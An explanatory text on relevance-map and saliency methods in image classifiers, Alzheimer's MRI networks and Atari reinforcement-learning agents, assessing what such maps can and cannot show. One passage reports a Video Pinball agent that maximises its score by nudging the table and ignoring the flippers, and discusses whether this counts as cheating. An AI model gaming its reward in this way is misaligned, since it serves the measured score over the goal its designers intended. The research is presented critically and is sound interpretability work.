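A partial map still doesn't show what a channel responds to, so Achtibat and colleagues collect example images in which the channel received the most relevance and crop them to the relevant part. Researchers more often choose images in which the channel is most active. But a channel can be very active without affecting the output, so these examples may give the wrong idea of what the network uses it for.

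For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, an ordinary relevance map highlighted mainly the head. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) separated channels that Achtibat and colleagues named "red spot" and "black eyes", both on the head, from two "dots" channels on the body. Dotted texture was the most relevant feature. The researchers chose these names subjectively by looking at example images, so a name could be wrong.

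CRP can also distinguish channels that respond to the same thing but affect predictions differently. Achtibat and colleagues found four channels in an image classifier that all responded to pictures of buttons or keys. In explanations of the class "remote control", the channels for round buttons received positive relevance and one for square keyboard keys received negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were almost reversed.

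Achtibat and colleagues also used CRP to investigate a watermark. VGG-16's relevance map for an ImageNet photograph of a safe highlighted a horizontal band in the middle, where there was faint writing. The channels involved were most relevant on pictures with written characters. The researchers switched off the 20 most relevant of these channels one after another and recorded the network's confidence. They found that the watermark helped the network recognise the safe but was not decisive. Because the experiment changed the network rather than the picture, it measured everything those channels contributed to the prediction, not just the effect of the watermark.

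A search for other images in which one of these channels was relevant found similar watermarks in photographs of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers. The same channel also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. Removing it altogether might therefore harm legitimate classifications, and Achtibat and colleagues suggest correcting only the affected classes.

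They also tested whether CRP helps people recognise an unwanted cue. They trained two image classifiers, one of which had learned to use a thick black border, and showed participants explanations for images with this border. Participants had to decide whether the border had influenced the prediction.

| Explanation | Correctly said "yes" | Correctly said "no" |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
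| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50% in both columns. People who saw integrated gradients did little better, yet they reported the highest confidence, about 77%. CRP led to the most correct answers but was rated the least clear, so asking people whether an explanation seems clear is a poor way to evaluate it. One limitation of the study is that participants knew which cue to look for, and finding an unknown one is harder.

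### Brain scans and the outline left by preprocessing

In medicine, it can be unclear whether a cue is legitimate. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, studied networks that distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. They used 1,980 brain scans, half from 159 patients and half from 201 healthy people matched by age and sex. They kept each person's scans in the same part of the data, so the networks could not score well on the test by recognising individuals.

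Before a scan is given to such a network, software often removes the skull and other tissue around the brain. This step, called skull-stripping, leaves the brain on a black background with a sharp outline. Tinauer and colleagues computed maps with the z⁺-rule and found most of the relevance near this outline. They suspected that the networks relied on the brain's size and shape and hardly used the contrast between its grey and white matter.

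To test this, they trained new networks on scans converted to pure black and white, which removes the texture of the tissue. They used three brightness thresholds and up to 30 training runs for each kind of image. Networks trained on ordinary skull-stripped scans averaged 81.6% accuracy. With the black-and-white versions, accuracy was 78.1%, 79.6% and 81.6%, depending on the threshold. Accuracy was still 78.1% at the lowest threshold, which keeps most of the brain white and leaves something close to a silhouette. On ordinary scans with the skull left in place, accuracy was only 71.1%.

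The new networks, trained on black-and-white images, were nearly as accurate as the original, so shape alone is sufficient for nearly the same accuracy. This doesn't show that the original network relied on shape, because the new networks had no texture to use. The evidence that it did comes mainly from the relevance maps, which agreed only moderately between the networks trained on ordinary and on black-and-white skull-stripped scans, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.58. The z⁺-rule is also a questionable choice here, because its maps tend to mark whatever strongly activates a network, and a sharp edge against black would do that in almost any network. A more direct test would be to change the outline of the scans and run the original network on the altered scans.

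The networks can do well even when the outline doesn't come from skull-stripping. With the skull left in place, they reached 78.0% accuracy on black-and-white scans at the highest threshold. At this threshold, the maps also included internal structures such as the fluid-filled ventricles and the hippocampus, a region that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease.

Tinauer and colleagues call the result shortcut learning, but it is only partly comparable to the horse tag. The copyright notice had nothing to do with horses, while the brain outline reflects both the stripping software and loss of brain volume, a recognised sign of Alzheimer's disease. A different stripping program could still change the outline and with it the diagnosis. Innani and colleagues raise a similar concern about tissue images. They describe gradient-based and related maps as correlational rather than causal, and as sensitive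 to differences between scanners, stains and institutions.

### Correcting a classifier after finding the cue

Finding a cue is useful mainly if someone can then remove its influence. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, April 2026) compared five ways to do this on deliberately difficult data. In the simplest dataset, Squares, a network must judge whether a small square is dark or bright, but in 98% of the training images the background's brightness also indicates the answer. A network trained on these images was right on 97.5% of validation images with the same correlation and 51.1% of test images without it.

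The other datasets contained smiling and unsmiling faces with a watermark of varying strength; faces with blond or other hair, where the cue was the person's sex; tissue samples whose colouring differed between two hospitals; and ovarian follicles, whose size is a misleading guide to their stage of growth. Except for the follicles, each dataset had two versions with different distributions of the cue, making nine set-ups. These versions had only 1,000 images for training and validation.

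Delzer and Bender tested the following methods:

- **Deep feature reweighting** retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from every combination of class and cue.
- **Group DRO** gives more weight during training to combinations on which the network does badly.
- **P-ClArC** finds a direction in a hidden layer that represents the cue and removes it from the activations.
- **RR-ClArC** finds the same kind of direction and retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it.
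- **Counterfactual knowledge distillation** (CFKD) alters images until the network changes its answer. If a teacher says that the true class has not changed, the altered image joins the training data with its original label.

All the methods except CFKD rely on labels marking which images contain the cue, and these labels are rarely available. Delzer and Bender therefore ran these methods once with the true labels and once with labels they obtained by applying SpRAy to CRP relevance. The table gives the accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and cue, first with true labels and then with SpRAy labels.

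| Set-up | Uncorrected | Reweighting | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, version 1 | 51.1 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Squares, version 2 | 68.1 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling, version 1 | 51.3 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Tissue, version 2 | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 75.4 |
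| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 83.9 |
| Average | 63.7 | 69.6 / 65.7 | 71.0 / 70.2 | 77.6 / 74.3 | 79.1 / 75.8 | 85.0 |

With SpRAy labels, every method improved on the uncorrected networks on average, though usually by less than with true labels. RR-ClArC was the least dependable: on the follicles, networks corrected with it using SpRAy labels did worse than uncorrected ones.

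These averages overstate SpRAy's performance, because they include only the set-ups in which it produced usable labels. It failed in the other four, including both versions of the blond-hair task. Even in the first version of the smiling task, only 20% of the 30 unsmiling faces that SpRAy put in the strong-watermark group belonged there. This is disappointing, since SpRAy's best-known success was finding a copyright notice on horse pictures. But that notice was either present or absent and appeared on a fifth of the horse pictures, while this watermark was on every face and varied only in strength. The rare combinations also had only ten images each.

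SpRAy sometimes found a different pattern from the one Delzer and Bender were looking for. It grouped some tissue images by a black bar covering part of the picture, and some faces by background colour. These may be real cues that the researchers introduced by accident when they selected the images. Such clusters could not serve as labels for the intended cue, though they were still useful as a warning.

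The procedure also took much more human judgement than the description of SpRAy suggests. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots, after trying many settings and network layers. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the cue could have got the same results.

CFKD did best in six of the nine set-ups, but it had help from a teacher, a second network trained on balanced data that stood in for a human expert. In practice, a person would have to judge many altered images. Bender had also helped develop CFKD, so a comparison by an unconnected group would be valuable. Deep feature reweighting was at a disadvantage because it normally uses images held back from the original training, and Delzer and Bender had none to spare.

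The shortage of images also made it hard to choose settings. Outside the follicle dataset, each rare combination had only two validation images, so its measured accuracy could only be 0, 50 or 100%. The follicle dataset had more, but the version of P-ClArC that Delzer and Bender chose using them had a test accuracy of 76.6%, while a version that computed the cue's direction differently would have reached 81.1%.

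## What relevance maps showed about agents playing Breakout and Video Pinball

In the same study that found the source tag on horse photographs, Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP relevance maps to describe the strategies of agents playing two Atari games, Breakout and Video Pinball. They also followed how the Breakout maps changed during training. Inferring a strategy from a map is harder than spotting a tag, because a relevance map explains one Q-value at one moment and a strategy connects many decisions over time.

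### From a Q-value to a map of the screen

The agents were deep Q-networks of the 2015 design, with three convolutional and two fully connected layers. In Breakout, the network had four outputs: move left, move right, do nothing and press the fire button, which serves a new ball. The agent repeated each chosen action for four frames. All its actions were random when training began, and the proportion then fell steadily to 10%. The trained agents still took 10% of their actions at random.

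Lapuschkin and colleagues started the backward pass from the highest Q-value, that of the agent's preferred action. They used the w²-rule in the lowest layer, so that the black background could receive relevance, and the z⁺-rule in all the others. They added up the relevance over the four input frames, divided the map by its largest absolute value and enlarged it to the size of the screen. Because of this division, brightness cannot be compared between maps.

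These rules limit what the maps can show. Under the w²-rule, each neuron in the first layer spreads its relevance over an 8 × 8 pixel patch, whatever the patch contains. A column of Breakout bricks is about four pixels wide at this scale, so a neuron that responds to the edge of a brick also assigns relevance to the gap beside it. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a later LRP study of several training algorithms, also uses the w²-rule in the first layer.

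The z⁺-rule tends to produce the same pattern whichever output the backward pass starts from. Sixt and colleagues note that the patterns converge more slowly in convolutional layers with overlapping patches than in fully connected layers. But a DQN's fully connected layers are at the top, where the backward pass starts, so the maps for "left" and "right" probably look very similar.

### Breakout: the ball, the tunnel and the space above the wall

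A Breakout player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to keep a ball bouncing against a wall of bricks. Each hit removes a brick and scores points. Early in the game, almost all the relevance lay on the ball. The paddle received strong relevance only for a moment, as the falling ball came close, and the area around the bricks received weak, evenly spread relevance.

The ball doubles its speed once it hits a brick in the third row. After that, the agent sent the ball mostly towards the leftmost column, and the relevance was divided between the ball and that part of the wall. Once the column was gone, the ball could fly through the gap and bounce between the ceiling and the top of the wall, which scores quickly without the paddle. A cloud of relevance then stayed above the wall, even while the ball was below it. Lapuschkin and colleagues say this cloud clearly reveals the agent's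 strategy of keeping the ball above the wall.

The cloud could also have a simpler cause. A Q-value estimates future reward, and a board with an open tunnel leads to a lot of reward almost regardless of the next move. A network that had learned only to assign high Q-values to such boards might produce the same cloud.

If the same agent lost a ball late in the game while the paddle was away from the centre, it did not serve another until a random action pressed the fire button. With random actions switched off, it never served again. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined one of these deadlocks, which began at time step 764. Relevance on the paddle peaked about ten steps earlier, when the agent moved the paddle right to meet the ball. It rose again slightly as the ball went past, then fell to almost zero. The agent kept choosing "right" although the paddle was already half hidden at the edge of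 the screen and could go no further.

The deadlock occurred because the picture had stopped changing, and a network that receives the same input computes the same Q-values and selects the same action. This can be explained without a relevance map, but the map also showed that the paddle contributed little to the Q-value at this point. Lapuschkin and colleagues suspect that the agent had seen too few nearly empty boards during training. They also see a lack of understanding, since the agent had learned to serve the ball at the start of a game but did not do so here. Training another agent on more of these boards would test the first explanation, but they do not report doing this.

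### Video Pinball without the flippers

A pinball player normally uses flippers at the bottom of the table to keep the ball in play. The player can also nudge the table, but Video Pinball penalises too much nudging as a "tilt". The agent controlled the ball entirely by nudging, without incurring the penalty.

At first, the relevance lay on the ball and on a pipe-like structure at the top right. The agent moved the ball through this structure exactly four times, which earned an extra ball. During these passes, relevance also fell on a row of icons at the bottom of the screen that changed with each pass. After the fourth pass, the screen flashed white and the relevance moved from the icons to a similar structure at the top left. The agent nudged the ball to this second structure and repeatedly moved it through. Each pass scored points and raised a bonus awarded when the ball is lost. The flippers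 received no noticeable relevance throughout.

Lapuschkin and colleagues discuss whether this counts as cheating. The agent obeyed the rules of the program and maximised its reward, as it was trained to do. On a real table, however, a few strong shoves would trigger the tilt mechanism, and the agent would probably do badly if an update to the game restricted nudging. Its score did not reveal this weakness, because the agent played better than humans.

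They also used SpRAy, the clustering procedure from the previous section, to group the relevance maps from about 95 seconds of play in each game. The Breakout maps fell into two or three main clusters. One covered the early game, when the wall was mostly intact, and another covered the final stage, when the ball was above the wall. For Video Pinball, one cluster matched the early phase at the top right, which took about 30% of the time, and two more matched the phase at the top left, which took about half. Clustering the screen images instead of the maps produced many more small clusters.

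The clustering supports dividing each game into phases. It is weaker evidence that the agent had a plan for each phase, because much of the relevance follows the ball. For example, the two clusters from the top left of the pinball table differ mainly in whether the ball was high or low.

### Following the maps through training

To study how the Breakout strategy developed, Lapuschkin and colleagues trained six networks for 200 epochs of 100,000 weight updates each. They saved a snapshot of every network after each epoch, 1,200 in all. They then had a fully trained network play for 2,000 frames and selected 500 early and 500 late frames. They gave every snapshot the same 1,000 frames as input.

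They measured the relevance in three regions:

- **Ball:** a rectangle around the ball with a margin of two pixels, counted only when the ball was below the bricks.
- **Paddle:** a rectangle with the same margin, counted only when it did not overlap the ball's.
- **Tunnel:** the cleared pixels in the leftmost and rightmost columns of the wall.

A large region would collect more relevance than a small one even if the relevance were spread evenly. They therefore calculated the relative relevance r, which divides an object's share of the relevance by its share of the area:

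r = (relevance on object / total relevance in frame) · (area of frame / area of object)

Suppose the ball's region covers 16 pixels and receives 10% of the relevance. The frame has 84 × 84 = 7,056 pixels, so r = 0.10 · 7,056/16, or about 44. The average pixel in the region therefore has about 44 times as much relevance as the average pixel in the frame. A value of 1 would mean that the two averages were equal. If a tunnel of 160 pixels also received 10% of the relevance, its score would be only 4.4. The measure is useful for following one object over time, but comparing the scores of a ball and a tunnel can be misleading about how much relevance each received.

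Relative relevance rose first for the ball and a few epochs later for the paddle. The tunnel's relevance began to rise later, after roughly 40 epochs according to the paper's text or 50 according to a figure caption. It increased until about epoch 80 and then stayed almost constant.

This result is more convincing than a single map because every snapshot of the network was given the same frames. An agent early in training would rarely open a tunnel in its own games, so there would be nothing to measure. With the frames fixed, the changes in the maps must have come from the networks' weights. The maps therefore cannot just show where the objects on the screen are, which is a common worry about the z⁺-rule.

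The ball gained relevance before the networks could play even moderately well. Lapuschkin and colleagues infer that the convolutional layers had already learned to detect the moving objects, while the upper layers could not yet turn this information into good moves. They explain the order in which the ball, paddle and tunnel gained relevance by how soon each affects the reward. The ball's position directly predicts a gain or a loss, the paddle affects the reward only through the ball's later movement, and a tunnel brings a reward after many more steps.

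Experience may explain the order equally well, because the ball appears in almost every frame, but an agent sees open tunnels only after it has become good enough to make them. The paper does not report how often each snapshot dug a tunnel in its own games, so it is unclear whether the relevance rose before or after the agent started digging tunnels.

### Network depth and replay memory

Lapuschkin and colleagues repeated the measurements with two other networks:

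| Network | Convolutional layers | Fully connected layers | Development of the maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 design | 3 | 2 | Ball, then paddle, then tunnel |
| 2013 design | 2 | 2 | Ball and paddle about 5 epochs later; tunnel score rises in two stages and ends higher |
| Small network | 3 | 1 | Ball and paddle very early; tunnel never becomes important |

The small network's play matched its relevance maps: it followed the ball with the paddle but returned it only three times out of four, and it stayed below human level. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that a third convolutional layer helps a network recognise objects sooner, and that a network with only one fully connected layer has too little capacity for advanced strategies. But the 2013 design is a poor test of depth because it also has fewer filters and half as many neurons in its hidden fully connected layer.

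They also varied the size of the replay memory, which stores past game situations. The program trains on random batches from this memory and replaces the oldest entries when it is full. The standard size was 1 million situations. With a memory of 50,000, relevance began to shift to the tunnel earlier but more gradually, and the tunnel's final score was lower. With 5 million, the shift came later and more abruptly, and the final score was higher.

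They argue that a large memory keeps many situations from clumsy early games, so the agent learns about tunnels later. A small memory discards these situations quickly but holds too few from advanced games. This fits the idea that the order in which an agent learns things depends partly on what it has seen.

### The small spread between Q-values

A Q-value mostly reflects how promising the state is, as an earlier section explained with Q-values of 10.2 for left and 10.0 for right. Lapuschkin and colleagues measured the spread between the actions as

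Δq = (q_max − q_min) / q_max

In the example, Δq is 0.2/10.2, or about 0.02. A relevance map of the higher Q-value therefore distributes a total about fifty times as large as the difference in Q-values that determined the move.

In Breakout, Δq fluctuated without a clear pattern after two epochs of training. Peaks began to appear after 20 epochs. After 200 epochs, Δq was close to zero except when a falling ball had reached the height at which the agent needed to act. These peaks grew when the ball sped up, because the agent had less time to correct a wrong move. While the ball was above the wall, the choice of action hardly mattered.

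The spread is small in other games too. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that when a trained agent played Seaquest, a submarine game, the best action's Q-value exceeded the second-best action's by only about 0.04 on average. That is less than 0.3% of the average state value, which was about 15.

The network may give the tunnel relevance as part of a valuable state without using it to choose a move. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) studied agents with separate outputs for these two functions. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates the value of the state. They blurred small regions of the screen and measured how much the actor's and critic's outputs changed.

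In one Breakout game, the critic became sensitive to the far left of the wall within 20 frames and remained so for the next 70. Greydanus and colleagues call this a "tunneling mode". During training, the upper left corner became more important in the critic's map, while the actor's map came to focus on the ball and paddle.

If the same is true of a DQN, much of the tunnel's relevance reflects the estimate of future reward and does little to explain the next move. Starting LRP from the difference between two Q-values could test this, though not with the z⁺-rule, because its results depend too little on the starting point.

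### Why sensitivity analysis missed the tunnel

Lapuschkin and colleagues repeated the training study with sensitivity analysis, which uses the size of the gradient instead of relevance. The gradients were larger around the ball than on it. Their explanation is that the gradient marks where the ball would have to be to change the Q-value most. The gradients showed no response in the tunnel region for any of the six networks, so they did not reveal the change of strategy. The researchers conclude that LRP is the clearer of the two methods.

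It is certainly easier to read, but the comparison does not show which method is right about the tunnel. The pixels in an open tunnel are black, so LRP would also have given them no relevance if its lowest layer had used a rule that multiplies by the pixel's value. The w²-rule was a reasonable choice, since missing bricks may well matter to the network, but it also spreads relevance into the gap from neurons that respond to neighbouring bricks.

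The gradient is also limited, because it measures only the effect of small changes. A gradient near zero at a tunnel pixel means that slightly brightening that pixel would barely change the Q-value, but replacing the whole column of bricks might change it a lot.

A direct test would be to fill the tunnel with bricks and compare the Q-values. Lapuschkin and colleagues ran tests of this kind on the horse photographs but report none for the Atari agents, so the evidence for this part of the study is weaker.

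### What one can learn by watching

Lapuschkin and colleagues accept that people might work out an agent's strategy by watching it play. They argue that relevance maps make this much easier, because one game is enough to see that the agent tracks the ball, deliberately builds a tunnel or ignores the flippers.

However, the tunnels could be discovered just by watching the agent play. A recording shows the bricks in one column disappearing and the ball going through the gap. The 2015 paper that introduced this DQN had already described the tunnels, as Lapuschkin and colleagues acknowledge. The relevance map also shows that the tunnel region contributes to the Q-value, but it does not establish that the agent planned the tunnel.

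Saying that the agent "ignores" the flippers could mean that it never uses them or that its network makes little use of their pixels when it estimates the reward. A log of the agent's actions would be a more reliable way than a relevance map to check whether it ever used the flippers. The map suggests that the network also makes little use of their pixels, which a log can't show.

The maps were most useful where the agent's behaviour revealed little about what the network had learned. Someone watching Video Pinball would have no particular reason to think that the network used the icons at the bottom of the screen. An easy test is to hide the icons and check whether the agent still moves the ball to the left after four passes, since it might be responding to the white flash instead. The maps also showed relevance on the ball early in training, when the network could not yet play well and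 its play gave few signs that it had learned to detect the ball.

Saliency maps can also change how people interpret an agent's behavior. Greydanus and colleagues trained an agent that won over 95% of its games of Pong, often with a shot that the built-in opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But as the ball approached, their maps marked little except the agent's own paddle. This led them to suspect that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked against this predictable opponent. They would probably have missed this hypothesis without the maps, but testing it would require an opponent that behaved differently.

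### Testing claims by changing the game

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how often researchers had tested such interpretations. From 90 papers, they collected 46 claims about Atari agents that used saliency maps as evidence. In all 46, researchers took the highlighted areas to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only three of the claims had further experimental evidence. Some could hardly be tested, such as the claim that a Seaquest agent shot at a diver because it had "misunderstood" the diver as an enemy.

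Atrey and colleagues propose splitting each claim into three parts: which objects are salient, what the agent has learned about them, and what behaviour results. The researcher then changes the state of the game and checks whether the map changes as the claim implies. This avoids the unnatural images that they say blurring or masking pixels can produce.

They tested three claims this way on agents trained with A2C, an actor-critic algorithm, to play Breakout or Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. They used three kinds of saliency map, based on gradients, blurring small regions, and masking whole objects.

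| Claim | Change to the game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Breakout agent has learned to aim at tunnels | Shift or mirror the bricks, in some cases with the ball and paddle | The saliency did not follow the tunnel |
| The Amidar agent uses the displayed score to guide its route | Reset, randomise, freeze or count down the score | The agent earned less, but the saliency of the score hardly changed |
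| The Amidar agent looks out for nearby enemies | Move enemies closer or further away | The saliency of the enemies hardly changed |

In Breakout, the tunnel became less salient when the bricks moved left and more salient when they moved right. Atrey and colleagues conclude that the original salience pattern depended heavily on location. This is evidence against the agent having a general ability to recognise tunnels and aim at them, though it could still have learned to exploit a tunnel in one particular place.

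The score experiment supports saliency maps more than the paper's conclusion suggests. The maps highlighted the score, and changing the score harmed the agent's play, so the maps had identified something the agent depended on, although they didn't show how the agent used it. For the maps based on masking objects, changes in saliency had correlations of only 0.04 to 0.27 with changes in reward. The main text reports all but one of these correlations as statistically insignificant, but the appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four, so the relationship is detectable but weak.

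The claim about enemies came from the researchers' impression that enemies near the player were more salient. Over 1,000 frames, again using maps based on masking, the correlations between distance and saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations were between −0.06 and 0.04. People can evidently see a pattern in a series of maps that measurements do not support.

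Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can help explore an agent's behaviour but cannot explain it without other evidence. Since they tested neither LRP nor a DQN, their Breakout result does not show that LRP's relevance would also fail to follow a tunnel. Their objection to unnatural pixel changes doesn't apply to LRP, because LRP does not change the input.

The objection to inferring strategies does apply, because even a perfectly accurate division of the Q-value would show only which pixels it came from. In the Breakout study, Lapuschkin and colleagues measured the relevance on the tunnel and observed the agent digging one. The claim that the agent had learned the value of tunnels and planned ahead to build one remains an interpretation of those findings.

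### Giving the agent a nearly finished tunnel

Researchers can test this step without a relevance map. In *ToyBox*, Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) rebuilt Breakout so that they could stop the game, rearrange the board and let the agent continue. This is very difficult with the standard Atari emulator because it does not expose the game's state in a meaningful form.

They trained two agents with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, one for 10 million steps and the other for 50 million. They gave each agent boards with a single brick left in one column. An agent that had learned to use tunnels should quickly hit that brick, wherever the column was. They tested every brick position 30 times, with one life and the equivalent of four minutes of play per trial.

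Both agents sent the ball to roughly the same places regardless of the board's layout. The agent with less training favoured the right side, and the other favoured the centre column. Foley and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that the agents could exploit tunnels in general, and concluded that they were good at making only one specific tunnel. *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar result for an agent trained for 50 million steps, which quickly cleared one column in the centre. The two papers share several authors and use the same training set-up, so their results are only partly independent.

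The agents could also handle launch angles that they may never have seen in training, so they had not simply memorised a game. The better agent averaged 777 of a possible 864 points, so a high score in Breakout does not require a general idea of a tunnel.

A DQN might have learned differently from these agents, but a fixed habit of hitting the ball to the left would explain much of what Lapuschkin and colleagues saw. The agent would clear the leftmost column, the ball would break through, and the network would learn that such boards lead to high rewards. Their measurements cannot rule this out because they counted only tunnels in the two outermost columns, on frames from a network that already dug there. Giving their agent a nearly finished tunnel in the middle of the wall would show whether it had learned a habit or a more general strategy.

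### A sensible map and a fragile agent

In a more recent example, PPO agents playing Pong relied on the opponent's paddle to judge the ball's height, even though their importance maps looked reassuring. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which these maps marked the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of a player watching everything that matters. The built-in opponent moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball, so the paddle's position roughly matches the ball's height. The agents played worse when researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved.

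The map had highlighted the opponent's paddle, but people had an innocent explanation for it. The tag in the horse photographs looked suspicious because it should play no part in recognising a horse. But almost every object in a game has some legitimate use, so an unwanted shortcut is harder to notice.

Blüml and colleagues then tested agents on altered versions of Atari games, most of them easier than the originals. In one version of Freeway, the cars that the player must avoid have stopped moving. More than 120 people each played one of 15 games, and average human scores were higher on the altered version in 13 of them. The agents, including DQNs, did much worse on most of the altered games. Even the most robust type of deep agent lost over half its performance on 10 of the 15. These results show that a high score on the original game is weak evidence of what an agent has learned, though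 they do not identify the shortcut in each game.

Changing the game tests one claim about an agent, but checking a whole map would require knowing how the agent's network works. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, argue that researchers lack this knowledge for Atari agents, so a plausible map can still be wrong. They rebuilt the Atari console as a program that gradients can pass through, and its screen and memory exactly matched the original emulator's on 64 games. Researchers can use it to test explanation methods on a complex system whose workings they know completely. It does not show how a trained agent works, because the agent's network is separate from the console.

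## A more selective rule for game agents, and whether its maps helped people

On a busy game screen, the z⁺-rule can give relevance to almost every object, and the viewer has to guess which ones mattered most. In *Enhancing Explainability of Deep Reinforcement Learning through Selective Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2019), Huber, Schiller and André proposed a stricter rule meant for people without a background in machine learning. They cited research on how people explain things to one another, which found that people prefer a few selected causes to a complete list. Huber's group later tested whether the new maps reflect an agent's network, and whether they help people understand an agent or choose between several.

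### Following the largest contribution

Under the argmax rule, a neuron passes all its relevance to the one input that contributed most to its sum:

R_(i←j) = R_j if x_i w_ij is the largest contribution to neuron j, and 0 otherwise

"Argmax" means the position of the largest value in a list. The rule conserves relevance because each neuron passes on exactly what it received. In the lower layer of the small network, with the input (2, 1), x₁ is the largest contributor to both hidden neurons. It contributes 2 to h₁, against −1 from x₂, and 2 to h₂, against 1 from x₂. It therefore receives the relevance of both neurons, 2 and 3, for a total of 5, and x₂ receives 0, compared with 4 and 1 under the z⁺-rule.

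The argmax rule treats an ordinary neuron like a max-pooling neuron. Each neuron in the third convolutional layer of the 2015 DQN adds up contributions from 576 inputs, but the rule keeps only the largest, even if the second largest is almost equal. This makes the maps less stable. If x₂ rises from 1.99 to 2.01 in the small network, the argmax shares jump from (4.01, 0) to (0, 4.01), while the z⁺ shares only move from (2.02, 1.99) to (2, 2.01).

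Huber and colleagues use the argmax rule only between convolutional layers. They keep the z⁺-rule in the fully connected layers so relevance can still reach many different features in the last convolutional layer. They also use the z⁺-rule for the final step to the pixels, where the argmax rule would leave only a few isolated dots and marking the whole patch each neuron receives would hide which part mattered. Since the z⁺-rule gives black pixels no relevance, these maps could not have marked an open tunnel in Breakout, which the w²-rule did.

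### Networks with separate outputs for the state and the action

Many later versions of the DQN use a dueling network. After the convolutional layers, it splits into two streams of fully connected layers. One stream estimates the value V of the state, and the other estimates an advantage A for each action. The network combines them into Q-values:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − (1/N) Σ_i A(s, a_i)

where N is the number of actions. Subtracting the mean advantage prevents the network from moving a constant back and forth between the two streams. It also means that V equals the average Q-value over all actions, good and bad.

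LRP needs a rule for dividing the Q-value between the streams. Huber and colleagues treat the advantage minus the mean as the second stream's contribution, and set negative contributions to zero, as in the z⁺-rule:

V⁺ = max(0, V) and A⁺ = max(0, A − mean A)

R_V = V⁺ / (V⁺ + A⁺) · Q and R_A = A⁺ / (V⁺ + A⁺) · Q

Suppose the state value V is 10, and the advantages are 0.5 for moving left, 0.3 for moving right and 0.1 for staying put. The mean advantage is 0.3, so the Q-values are 10.2, 10.0 and 9.8. For "left", the value stream receives a relevance of 10 and the advantage stream 0.2, so only about 2% of the relevance goes to the part of the network that distinguishes the actions. Huber and colleagues colour the value stream's relevance red and the advantage stream's green, so a viewer can look at the advantage stream's share separately.

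If both contributions are negative, the formulas pass on no relevance. Huber and colleagues justify this by saying that there is no evidence for the action. This cannot happen for the agent's preferred action, because the largest advantage is never below the mean. A negative state value causes a different problem. If V is −1 in the example, the Q-value for "left" is −0.8, and the advantage stream receives all of it as relevance, even though that stream raised the Q-value by 0.2.

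The treatment of the mean also has a weakness, because the backward pass through the advantage stream starts only at the neuron for the chosen action. A feature that raises all the advantages equally can therefore receive relevance even though it has no effect on the Q-values. One could remove this relevance by subtracting the average weight over all actions, as Shrikumar and colleagues suggested for class scores.

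### Maps from three games

Huber and colleagues trained dueling networks on three Atari games and compared the argmax rule with the z⁺-rule on a screen from each.

| Game | z⁺-rule | Argmax rule |
|---|---|---|
| Enduro, a driving game | Cars and the edge of the road | Cars just ahead of the player |
| Space Invaders | Most of the aliens and all the obstacles | Aliens on the outer edge of the formation |
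| Ms. Pacman | Nearly every object in the maze | The area around the player |

In Enduro, gradient maps from the paper that introduced dueling networks had also marked the area ahead of the player's car, but too coarsely to pick out single cars. In Space Invaders, the player's cannon can hit only the aliens on the edge of the formation. The argmax maps therefore look sensible, and they are clearly more selective, but the argmax paper does not measure whether they are more faithful to the network.

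Based on the Space Invaders map, Huber and colleagues suggested that an optimal strategy may not need the obstacles, which the player can use as cover. This hypothesis is untested, and the map supports it only weakly. The z⁺-map of the same screen marked all the obstacles, and the argmax map may omit them only because the argmax rule discards every contribution except the largest. Even if this agent's network did ignore the obstacles, a better agent might use them. Comparing the agent's scores with and without the obstacles would show whether this agent needs them.

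A simpler way to get a selective map is to compute a z⁺-map and display only the highest values. When Huber and colleagues showed the top 42 values, the result for Space Invaders resembled the argmax map, but in Ms. Pacman the player's position disappeared. They object that each game would need its own threshold. They also point out that discarding values breaks conservation, so comparing the brightness of two maps would no longer show which Q-value was higher. Rescaling the maps for display, as the group did in its later user study, also prevents this comparison.

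### Nearly the same map for every action

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, ran the randomisation test on the argmax maps. For 1,000 states from a game of Ms. Pacman, they compared the maps before and after randomisation using rank correlation, SSIM and a measure of edge similarity. To allow for maps that differ only in sign, they also compared each original with an inverted copy of the post-randomisation map and kept the higher similarity.

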